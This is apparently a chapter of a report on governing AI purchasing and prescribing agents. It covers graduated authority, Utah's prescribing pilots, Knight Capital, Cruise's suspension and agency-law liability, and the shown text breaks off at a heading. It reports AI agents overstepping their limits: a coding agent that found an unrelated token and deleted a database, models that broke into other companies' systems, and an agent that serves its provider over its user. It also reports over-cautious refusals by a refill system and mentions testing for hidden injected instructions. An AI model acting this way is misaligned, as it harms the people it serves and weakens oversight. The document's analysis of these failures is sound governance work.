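Suppose shutting the agent down costs $300 a day, because someone has to place the orders by hand, and a serious fault costs $2,000 a day. If s is the chance that such a fault exists, leaving the agent running costs $2,000 × s a day on average. Shutting it down is therefore worthwhile only when s is above 15%.

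The company could instead require a person to approve any order of screws, packaging or paper above $500. With about four such orders a day at $15 a check, approval costs $60 a day. If it prevents 80% of the loss, the expected daily cost is 60 + 400 × s, which gives the company a better choice over a wide range:

| Chance of a serious fault | Best choice with two settings | Best choice with approval as well |
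|---|---|---|
| Below about 4% | Leave the agent alone | Leave the agent alone |
| 4% to 15% | Leave the agent alone | Require approval |
| 15% to 60% | Shut it down | Require approval |
| Above 60% | Shut it down | Shut it down |

Without the middle setting, a company does too little in the second row and too much in the third. But the advantage of that setting depends on how much of the loss the reviewer prevents. If approval prevented only 20%, it would never be cheaper than both other choices.

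### The steps between full authority and shutdown

The company has several intermediate settings to choose from, and it can use different ones for different goods.

| Setting | What the agent may do | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limits | Place orders alone, but only up to $500 each | The expensive mistakes are in large orders |
| Approval required | Send an order once a person has confirmed it | A person can recognise the fault |
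| Recommendations only | Draft orders for a person to place | The agent may not respect the approval step |
| Suspension | Nothing | An attacker may control the agent, or its advice may mislead people |

Lower limits don't depend on anyone's attention, so they are the better choice when reviewers are busy or careless. Requiring approval and allowing only recommendations look similar to the person reading the orders, but an agent that needs approval still has a login to the ordering system, so a badly configured approval step could let an order through. An agent that only makes recommendations has no working login, so it can't place an order itself.

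Suspension also stops the company from learning anything new about the agent. If the agent keeps drafting orders, the head of purchasing can compare them with what a human buyer would have done to see whether the overpayments have stopped.

### Deriving authority from current evidence

A company could choose among these settings by judgement each time, or let software apply rules it wrote beforehand. Shajari proposes a system of the second kind, called assurance-conditioned continuous authorization. It works in five steps:

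1. The principal sets a ceiling, the most authority the agent may ever have.
2. The system selects the evidence that is both valid and applicable to present conditions. In symbols, a piece of evidence e counts at time t only if Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ) are both true, where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings.
3. That evidence supports claims about the agent, such as "it compares steel prices correctly in a stable market".
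4. The principal's policy converts the supported claims into the authority the agent has now, which can never exceed the ceiling.
5. If this authority differs from what the agent had before, the version number that approved actions carry, called the authority epoch, goes up by one.

The second step distinguishes evidence that is invalid from evidence that no longer applies. Suppose the company tested the agent on 500 past steel orders in January. The test report is genuine, recent and unaltered, so it is valid. But if steel cost about $900 a tonne throughout the test and has since doubled in price, the report may no longer apply. It could apply again if the price fell back, whereas a forged report would never count.

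The fifth step deals with actions that the system has approved but not yet carried out. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under epoch 41, and the order goes into a queue. Before it reaches the broker, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. The software that controls the connection to the broker rejects the order because its epoch number is out of date, and the order then needs a complete new authorisation under the smaller limit. Nobody edited the policy, so a system that withdrew permission only after a rule change would have let the order through.

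The version number covers all of the agent's authority, so reducing one limit can also make harmless queued orders stale. Software can authorise those orders again in moments, but if a person had approved them, the company might have to ask that person again.

The company can also restore an agent's authority when new evidence supports it. It should count only evidence that the agent cannot write or edit, because an attacker controlling the agent could otherwise use false success reports to regain that authority.

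Shajari tested the design only in trading, with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The scenarios covered reducing authority, restoring it and rejecting stale orders. They show that the software can follow its rules, but not that the rules give an agent the right amount of authority or reduce losses. Writing the rules is probably the harder part. If nobody recorded that the January test assumed stable prices, nothing would prompt the system to reduce the agent's authority when the price of steel doubled.

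### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a simpler version of the same idea, in which an AI system starts with little authority and gains more as evidence accumulates. The state can temporarily waive its rules so that a company can test a new technology under supervision. In October 2026, it began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne.

Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions has three stages, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The second-stage reviews are daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments,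 and it does not treat severe acne.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed contract with its partners, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal. Any change to the proposal needs written approval from all the parties, so a good record in treating acne does not entitle the company to start prescribing tablets.

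The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter checks at the start than the press reports do, but less frequent ones later. Two independent physicians must approve each early prescription. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out automatic treatment. Physicians review decisions weekly in the second stage and check a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions in the last.

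These benchmarks matter more than the patient counts. If supervision loosened after the 100th patient regardless of the results, the system would gain authority simply by staying in use.

### What 100 clean cases can rule out

Suppose physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients' prescriptions. As with audit samples, dividing three by the number of cases gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, so 100 cases without an error rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. They don't rule out a rate of 1%, because a system that got one prescription in 100 wrong would still have a 37% chance of making no errors in the first 100.

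With 500 clean cases, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both limits would double if the physicians noticed only half of the errors.

A 3% limit on the rate of wrong prescriptions may be acceptable for an acne cream, since a patient with irritated skin can stop using it. If the true rate were 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription. A physician would have a chance to correct each one within a day, according to the press account, or within a week, according to the office's. The same 100 cases would be poor grounds for letting a system prescribe a drug that could cause lasting harm in a day.

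There will probably be much less evidence on hard stops. If only two of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the system blocks both, it has passed two tests of that rule. A system that misses more than three quarters of such patients could still block both. The company could get better evidence by testing the rule on several hundred invented patients, which would put nobody at risk.

An agreement rate of 95% is also only an estimate. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. ASCO AI in Oncology quotes Nolla as saying that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. Even an exact rate would not show whether the disagreements were matters of preference or dangerous mistakes.

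### Results from the refill pilot

Nolla's pilot is too new to show much, but Utah has a longer record from Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 with a physician approving every renewal. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

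For every 100 requests, the system recommended about six renewals that a physician questioned, and held back about nine that a physician would have approved. In the physicians' judgement, its errors caused unnecessary delay somewhat more often than they risked harm. A second physician reviewed the questioned renewals and usually agreed with the system, so at least one of the two physicians supported 97% of its recommendations.

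Those physicians work for Doctronic, and the state has begun its own review. The physicians also judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had collected. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that renewing a prescription often requires someone to notice that a patient's condition has changed or that a laboratory test is overdue. If the AI doesn't ask about the test, a physician who reads only its notes may agree with a bad renewal.

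Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more medicines. This might reduce needless delay, but it would also weaken the evidence collected so far, because physicians' agreement with a cautious system shows little about how often they would agree with a less cautious one. In Shajari's terms, the earlier results would still be valid but might no longer apply to the retuned system.

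Utah has already corrected a similar problem. The original terms let Doctronic move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total, even if nearly all were for blood pressure drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 renewals, and the office still has to approve the move. For each group, 250 renewals without an error would rule out error rates above about 1.2%.

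The better test takes longer. Citing data that Doctronic gave the state, Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September, or at most 67 a month. If only completed requests count, a group that makes up a tenth of them would need more than three years to reach 250, and Utah's law limits a pilot to three years. Medicines that few people take may therefore never leave full review unless the state accepts other evidence.

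Staging also delays evidence about whether the system is worth having. After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. The office had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. In the first phase, physicians check everything and patients still wait for a physician, so it can show little about the time the system might save.

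### Knight Capital and automatic limits

Utah's physicians can review each day's prescriptions within a day, but some automated systems do serious damage before anyone reads an alert. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market, but missed the eighth. Orders that reached that server activated an old function that no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough, so it kept trading. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades and built up positions worth about $6.65 billion.

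US rules already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that look like mistakes. The Securities and Exchange Commission found Knight's controls inadequate and fined it $12 million. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. At the average pace that morning, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

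Before the market opened, the system also sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight did not treat such emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff searched for the cause while the system kept trading. They then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the losses worse.

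Returning to an earlier version can therefore fail like any other change. It is safer to cut the agent's authority before repairing the software, and doing so doesn't require knowing the cause of the problem. A $2 million limit would have worked equally well whether the cause was a missed server, a misunderstood instruction or a thief.

The furniture company's monthly quota of $150,000 for unattended orders is a limit of this kind, but the agent could use it all in an afternoon. The company could add a rule that moves the agent to "approval required" if it spends more than $5,000 in an hour. The rule would cause some false alarms, such as when the workshop restocks after a holiday, and those orders would wait until someone looked at them.

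Because approval is a mild response, the company can use a sensitive alarm. With the figures in the first example, moving to approval is worthwhile if one alarm in 25 reveals a serious fault, whereas shutting the agent down would require about one in six. The company should still count its false alarms, since the reviewer could get used to approving everything if they are frequent.

### California and the Cruise suspension

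Regulators have used similar steps with driverless cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. A company can therefore lose one permit and keep another.

Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, held all three in 2023. That August, one of its cars collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

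On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits but let it keep its permit for testing with a safety driver. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide.

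The cut in August reduced how many people the cars could harm, but each remaining car still had the fault that mattered in October. Lower limits work well against faults whose harm grows with the number or size of actions, but much less well against a fault that can cause severe harm in a single action. Removing the dangerous action or having a person supervise it works better for that kind of fault.

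In 2025, the DMV proposed rules that would let it formally impose partial restrictions, such as limiting a company's fleet size or where its cars may drive. The DMV relied on a company's agreement in August 2023, but a regulator with these powers would not have to. It could also match the restriction to the problem, for example by keeping cars out of a district where they block fire engines while letting them drive elsewhere.

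### Stopping in the middle of a task

Cruise's car did its worst damage while pulling over, a manoeuvre meant to make it safe. Pulling over is usually better than blocking traffic, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. The designers' rule for stopping was sensible, but it depended on the car correctly recognising what had happened.

Even after Knight stopped the unwanted trades, it had billions of dollars in positions that could lose money, so it still had to sell some shares and buy back others. A trading agent in that situation may need a restriction that lets it reduce its positions under a person's supervision but not increase them. As with a grant that expires during a task, the company should decide beforehand what a suspended agent may finish.

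Someone also has to be able to take over the work. In Utah, a severe harmful event triggers an immediate return to full physician review, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That helps patients only if the company still has enough physicians. The furniture company would likewise need enough staff if it required approval for all 1,000 monthly orders. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 83 hours, or half of one person's working month. A company that has dismissed its buyers may be unable to suspend its agent, even when there is strong evidence that it should.

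The company can prepare by keeping a list of the orders that must go out each day and, twice a year, having a person place them by hand. The exercise would also show how long the workshop can manage without the agent, which is the main thing the head of purchasing needs to know when deciding whether to stop it.

### Who may order a stop

The power to stop an agent is of little use if the people who notice problems don't have it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

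The state refused, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was still approving every refill. Officials described the board's role as advisory and kept for themselves the power to change or cancel the pilot. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

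The state's argument was reasonable at that stage, because physicians questioned roughly one in eleven of the recommended renewals and so were evidently not approving everything automatically. The argument would be weaker in the later phases, when medicines reach patients before a physician reviews the decision. The state office that approved the pilot also decides whether to stop it. The state says its only interest in the outcome is finding the best policy, but even a sincere official could hesitate to stop a pilot, since they may then have to explain why they started it.

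In Utah, moving a single case from the AI to a human requires no such decision. A pharmacist can send any AI-generated refill to a physician, and a patient can ask for a human at any time. Full review also resumes automatically after a severe event, so officials cannot delay it, but this depends on the company reporting the event within 24 hours.

California has given emergency services a narrow power of this kind. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, they can tell a driverless-car company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to issue that direction to its fleet. Emergency services do not have to prove that the cars are unsafe in general before they use this power.

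The furniture company could follow the same pattern by letting more people narrow the agent's authority than restore it. A workshop employee who receives the wrong screws could require approval for all screw orders, which would cost $15 an order until the head of purchasing investigates. Only the head of purchasing and the finance director together could lift the restriction. If employees start using this power to get their own orders through first, the company can identify them from its records.

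How quickly an agent is blocked depends on every step between the fault and the block. If an employee takes ten minutes to notice a fault, the head of purchasing takes twenty to answer the phone, and the withdrawal takes five to reach the proxy, an agent placing four orders a minute will send 140 orders in the meantime. Letting the employee impose the restriction directly would prevent 80 of those orders, while faster software could prevent at most 20.

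### The evidence needed to restore authority

After the packaging overpayments, the company might think there is a 30% chance that the agent has a lasting fault, one that spoils one large order in 20. It puts those orders under approval and watches. Suppose a working agent makes no such errors. After n correct orders, the odds that the fault exists are:

(0.3 / 0.7) × 0.95ⁿ

On the earlier figures, requiring approval stops being worthwhile when the chance of a fault falls below 3.75%. The agent reaches that point after 47 correct orders, or about 12 working days at four orders a day. If the reviewer catches only one bad order in five, each apparently correct order is weaker evidence, and the company needs 239 of them, or about 12 weeks' worth. A careless reviewer therefore lets more errors through and keeps a sound agent restricted for longer.

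If the company changes the agent, it has to start the calculation again. Suppose the vendor finds that the model was misreading bulk discounts and supplies a corrected version. The 30 correct orders from the old version are little evidence of how reliable the new one is. The company should run the new version on the three orders that went wrong, but those are an easy test, because the vendor designed the correction around them. Other discounted orders with known right answers would be a better test, and the company could run hundreds of them in an afternoon.

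A technical fix is not always enough to restore authority. The DMV also said that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging, and Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. A software update that changed what a car did after a collision could not make the company's safety reports believable. The DMV set no end date for the suspension and told Cruise what it had to do to reapply for its permits. Cruise never regained them, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

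A similar problem would arise if the furniture company found that orders were missing from the agent's log. The company could not use a clean record in that log to justify restoring any of the agent's authority until someone had repaired the log and compared it with the bank statements.

The setting the evidence comes from also matters. Two months of good drafts show that the agent can choose suppliers sensibly, but not what it does when it can spend money itself, because a person placed all of those orders. The company could restore the agent's login with a $500 limit and read every order for two weeks before letting it spend $10,000 at a time again.

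## Who answers in law for what an agent does

Suspending the purchasing agent prevents further bad orders, but somebody still has to pay for those it has already sent. Suppose its mandate allows it to order up to $10,000 of screws on its own, but a fault in the software that enforces the mandate lets through an order for $12,000. The supplier ships the screws and sends an invoice.

Courts use agency law to settle disputes over whether an order placed by a human buyer binds the buyer's company. The order is binding if the buyer had actual authority or appeared to have it, or if the company accepted the order afterwards.

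### An order the agent should not have placed

Actual authority covers what the principal asked for and whatever the agent could reasonably understand as part of the job. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who may spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 the next morning. The assistant can choose a $95 courier over the $75 post because the principal didn't name a carrier. An assistant who spends $150 exceeds this authority and owes the principal $50. The $12,000 order also lacks actual authority, since the mandate gives a figure.

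The company may have to pay for an order even if it exceeds the agent's limit, because apparent authority depends on what the company led the supplier to believe. If the company has paid for the agent's last thirty orders and never mentioned a limit, the supplier can reasonably assume that this order is authorised too. An order for $300,000 of screws would be different, because any supplier should have queried it. A limit therefore restrains the agent, but it gives the company little defence against suppliers unless the company has told them about it.

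Reid and colleagues describe a harder case. A buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the figure to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The seller did not know about the correction, so apparent authority would probably bind the buyer. Reid and colleagues expect the buyer to end up in the marketplace's dispute process. They suggest that agents seek confirmation before the final commitment, or that marketplaces allow a cooling-off period.

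Businesses face the same issue when their chatbots make promises. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a business that cancelled an order and refunded the deposit after its chatbot produced an invalid discount code. The customer's conduct made that case fairly easy. Air Canada had a weaker position in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, so it didn't need to treat the chatbot as an agent in the legal sense.

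A company ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards. If the head of purchasing learns about the $12,000 order and tells the workshop to use the screws, the company has ratified the order and owes the full price. It cannot accept part of the order and reject the rest. The agent still exceeded its authority, so the company should still repair the fault. It should also tell the supplier that the order was an exception, because each oversized order it pays for without saying so makes the next one look more authorised.

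### Where the analogy breaks down

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, an agent must be a person or an organisation that can hold rights and owe obligations, which software cannot do. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that US law does not hold an AI agent responsible when something goes wrong.

A human buyer who falsely claims authority may have to compensate the supplier, but the purchasing agent has no assets and owes no legal duties. If the supplier cannot establish apparent authority, it therefore has nobody to sue unless a court treats the order as the company's own act.

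*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws ideas from agency law but expressly does not apply it directly to AI. Kolt finds that the problems agency law addresses also arise with AI agents: a principal knows less than the agent about what the agent is doing, instructions are always incomplete, and the agent may serve someone else or pass work to helpers. However, Kolt finds that the traditional remedies are poorly suited to AI. Bonuses and penalties depend on the agent wanting something for itself, and building self-interest into software would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. People also struggle to keep up with monitoring AI agents.

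Kolt also argues that human agents mostly fail through bad motives, while AI agents often fail through lack of competence. The claim about AI agents needs qualifying, because an agent can be competent at its task and still exceed its authority. In AuthorizationBench, agents that completed their task overstepped about as often as agents overall.

Applying agency law literally could also reward carelessness. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal had, so a company might escape liability by supervising its software less. Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Kolt would also adapt the rule that makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Under that rule, a company that switched on the purchasing agent without testing it could not use the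 agent's independence as an excuse.

Other scholars want bigger changes. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that agency law has no adequate tools for "shadow principals", parties behind an agent other than the user it officially serves. Lee would adapt the law to reach them. Riedl and Desai illustrate the problem with a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the shopper's limit and the log looks normal. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, but the shopper may never discover that the cheaper offer existed. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) surveys the work of Lior, who considers it hard to identify the principal at all and would amend the law to recognise programs as agents. Even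 with that legal status, the software would have no money to pay the supplier.

### Dividing the loss

Several parties can contribute to one accident. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a Cursor coding agent running on an Anthropic model deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. The agent had a login problem while working in a test area, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. Better training might have stopped the agent, but so might keeping the token elsewhere or requiring a second confirmation before deletion.

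Kolt's test suggests a division like this for the purchasing agent:

| Party | What it controls | Losses it should usually bear |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing, warnings and updates | Faults that appear in many customers' agents |
| Deployer | The mandate, approvals, records and suspension | Orders that a sensible mandate would have stopped |
| User | The request and the facts behind it | Losses from a false or reckless request |
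| Outside service | Its own security and its response to a withdrawal | Harm after it ignored a notice or misused data |

An injured outsider should not have to work through this table to be compensated. The technician hurt by a defective gas fitting knows which company supplied the laboratory, but not which model chose the fitting. The deployer could pay the technician first and then recover a share from the developer.

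Contracts may block that second step. Standard vendor contracts cap damages at twelve months of fees, according to an insurance-industry report cited in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026). If the furniture company pays $2,000 a month for its agent, it could recover at most $24,000 of a $60,000 loss from a bad steel order. It would bear the other $36,000 even if the model alone caused the error.

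The law is less settled when an agent harms third parties during a developer's own tests. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other companies' systems. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A ruling could show how much care a court expects from a developer.

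### Fault-based and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, a company pays for harm only if it was careless. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its activity causes even if it was careful. In the earlier gas-fitting example, the $15 check prevents an average of $90 of harm per order but does not prevent another $10.

Either liability rule should make the company check, provided a court can tell whether it did. Under fault-based liability, the injured technicians bear the remaining $10 because the company took reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the company bears it.

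The liability rule affects whether the company delegates. Suppose the agent, including the check, costs $8 less per order than a human buyer who never makes this mistake. Under fault-based liability, the company uses the agent and gains $8 while technicians lose $10. Under strict liability, the company would bear that $10 loss, so it keeps the human buyer, which is better overall. If customers also gain $5 an order from faster delivery, the agent does more good than harm, but a strictly liable company still won't use it unless it can charge them for the speed. Strict liability can therefore discourage useful delegation when some of the benefits go to people who don't pay for them.

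Strict liability has an advantage where care is hard to observe. A court can check a log to see whether someone reviewed an order, but it would struggle to decide whether a developer should have run another 50,000 tests. A strictly liable developer has a reason to run every test that costs less than the harm it prevents, without a court first having to define carelessness.

Fault-based liability also usually covers only foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits highly unpredictable agents. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, answer that the law asks whether a person could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Since published incidents show agents taking unauthorised and irreversible actions, a deployer can hardly claim that the next one was unforeseeable. That seems right for an unwanted purchase or a deleted database, but it helps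 less with kinds of harm that nobody has yet seen.

### Insurance and a named sponsor

Strict liability does little if the company cannot pay. A firm with $1 million in assets that risks causing $5 million of harm has reason to take only as much care as a $1 million loss would justify. Compulsory insurance would compensate the victims, and an insurer that charged less to companies with tight quotas and good records would restore some of the incentive to take care.

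Insuring AI agents is difficult because many customers' agents may have the same fault. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $1 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $2 million. If every company runs the same model and all the agents fail together, the average payout is the same, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes $100 million. It then has to hold far more capital, charge more or refuse the business.

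Some insurers are limiting their exposure. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Companies should therefore check whether their general liability policies still cover AI agents. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would impede the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage and insure the risk. Although they are arguing for infrastructure they designed, the risk is indeed hard to price.

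Payment and explanation can come from different people. Marginal Revolution's post *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who opposes relying on legal personhood for AI. Rajagopalan observes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act without any such officeholder.

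A named sponsor, such as the head of purchasing, would answer for the agent. The company should normally pay for the harm, because a sponsor who risked personal ruin over every bad order would refuse the job or require approval for everything. Personal penalties make more sense for things the sponsor controls, such as hiding records or ignoring repeated alarms. The sponsor would also need the power to stop the agent, since otherwise they would take the blame for harm they couldn't prevent.

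### European rules and their dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) summarises two that matter for agents. Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, with stronger oversight for more autonomous systems. It also requires that overseers have real authority to halt the system and can stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on automation. Because human approvers catch so few dangerous actions, a deployer should measure that awareness rather than assume it.

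These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the first group. Ordinary purchasing is not among these examples, but the furniture company would be subject to the duties if it used an agent to screen job applicants.

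Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company might therefore install a screening agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years. Replacing the underlying model could count as a significant change, so companies that accept frequent updates can't count on keeping the exemption.

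The EU's revised product liability directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that their updates introduce.

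The directive protects individuals against death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It would not help the furniture company recover $12,000 spent on screws, because the loss is purely financial and fell on a business. For most purchasing mistakes, the company still depends on its contract with the vendor.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deployment, decide where a person must approve its actions, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. The framework is voluntary and leaves existing liability law in place, though a court might eventually use it as evidence of what careful deployers do.

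In the United States, older laws cover much of this question. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) applies in every state except New York, which has its own statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the state's version of the relevant rule, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions. So the furniture company cannot escape an order merely because no person saw it.

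UETA also contains a defence for mistakes. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10*, the individual must have made the error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes the defence more broadly, as letting individuals avoid transactions by an agent that gave them no chance to correct an error. The defence could protect a customer who typed 100 instead of 10 on the furniture company's automated order page, but it does not obviously protect the company when its own agent orders too much.

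An agent may also have its principal's permission to use a website but not the website owner's. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a browser agent that shopped through customers' accounts. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the agent. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the ruling meant that the user's consent alone may not be enough. An appeals court cancelled the order in August, but the case continues. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), computer-access claims now look harder to sustain when the agent works through a customer's own account and device, but retailers can still enforce their terms of service and sue in contract or tort.

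Existing financial rules can apply to AI agents even when regulators' guidance does not cover them. Guda and colleagues note that the US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on managing models expressly excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". But a lender that refuses credit must still give the applicant the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a clerk or a chain of agents made the decision. This rule remains in force even though, in 2025, a federal regulator withdrew its guidance on how it applies to AI.

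Guda and colleagues deployed agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, whereas checks by hand took several days. An internal audit and routine observation then found problems that security tests had missed. The agents had applied an outdated policy that put some customers through unnecessary checks, and some records of the agents' actions could not be matched to the customers concerned. A lender with such records may be unable to explain why it refused an applicant, even if it keeps plenty of logs.

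### What a certificate would test

The Amazon dispute raises the question of who decides whether a customer may use an agent. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, define a delegation right as an account holder's revocable right to let software use the privileges the holder already has, but no others. In their model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they know exactly how they will divide the gains.

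If the platform can block any agent, it can wait until the user and provider have built something useful and then demand a share. The user and provider expect this, so they invest too little. If the user alone decides whether to let an agent in, the platform can't make that threat, but the provider spends too little on safety because the platform and other people bear some of the harm. Under certified delegation, the platform must admit any agent that meets a standard and may refuse the rest.

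Zhang and Xu list the kinds of requirement that a certificate would impose. The tests below are illustrations for a purchasing agent.

| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Explicit authorisation | Ask the agent to place an order outside its mandate |
| Revocability | Withdraw access mid-task and look for orders that still go through |
| Auditability | Pick 50 orders and reconstruct who authorised each one |
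| Respect for rate limits | Run the agent on a site that allows four requests a minute |
| Data minimisation | Compare the data it copied with the data the task needed |
| Security | Hide false instructions in a product page |

The standard can be too strict. In the model, platforms can still veto an agent that fails it, so a standard that no agent can meet restores full platform control. A platform that sells its own shopping agent would have an obvious reason to ask for such a standard.

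Suppose each purchase by an agent is worth $2 to its user, and each harmful purchase costs other people $500. The agent does more good than harm if fewer than one purchase in 250 is harmful. An agent that makes one harmful purchase in 1,000 produces an average net benefit of $1.50 per purchase, but it would not qualify for a certificate that required a rate below one in 100,000. To show that an agent met that requirement, its vendor would need about 300,000 test purchases without a harmful one. At $2 a test, that would cost $600,000, and the vendor might have to repeat the tests after every major update. Because of this cost, a small vendor with a much safer agent might never apply.

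A lenient standard also needs a carefully designed test. About 750 test purchases without an error would support a claim that an agent errs less than once in 250, but the agent that errs once in 1,000 purchases would fail that test more than half the time. A better test would use 5,000 purchases, allow up to 12 errors, and cost $10,000. The same agent would pass almost every time, and an agent that errs once in 250 purchases would fail about 96% of the time.

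Zhang and Xu's simulations suggest that certification can beat both alternatives, but their parameters are illustrative. The result also depends on the certifier. If vendors choose and pay their own certifiers, certification could repeat the failures of Gujarat's pollution audits.

Registration is a weaker requirement than certification. A register would record which company answers for an agent and whom to contact, without testing whether the agent is any good. It costs little and would help a supplier trace an order or a victim find out whom to sue. Registration is probably enough for an agent that only requests quotations. Certification makes more sense for agents that spend money or handle other people's data.

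### Legal duties that software can check

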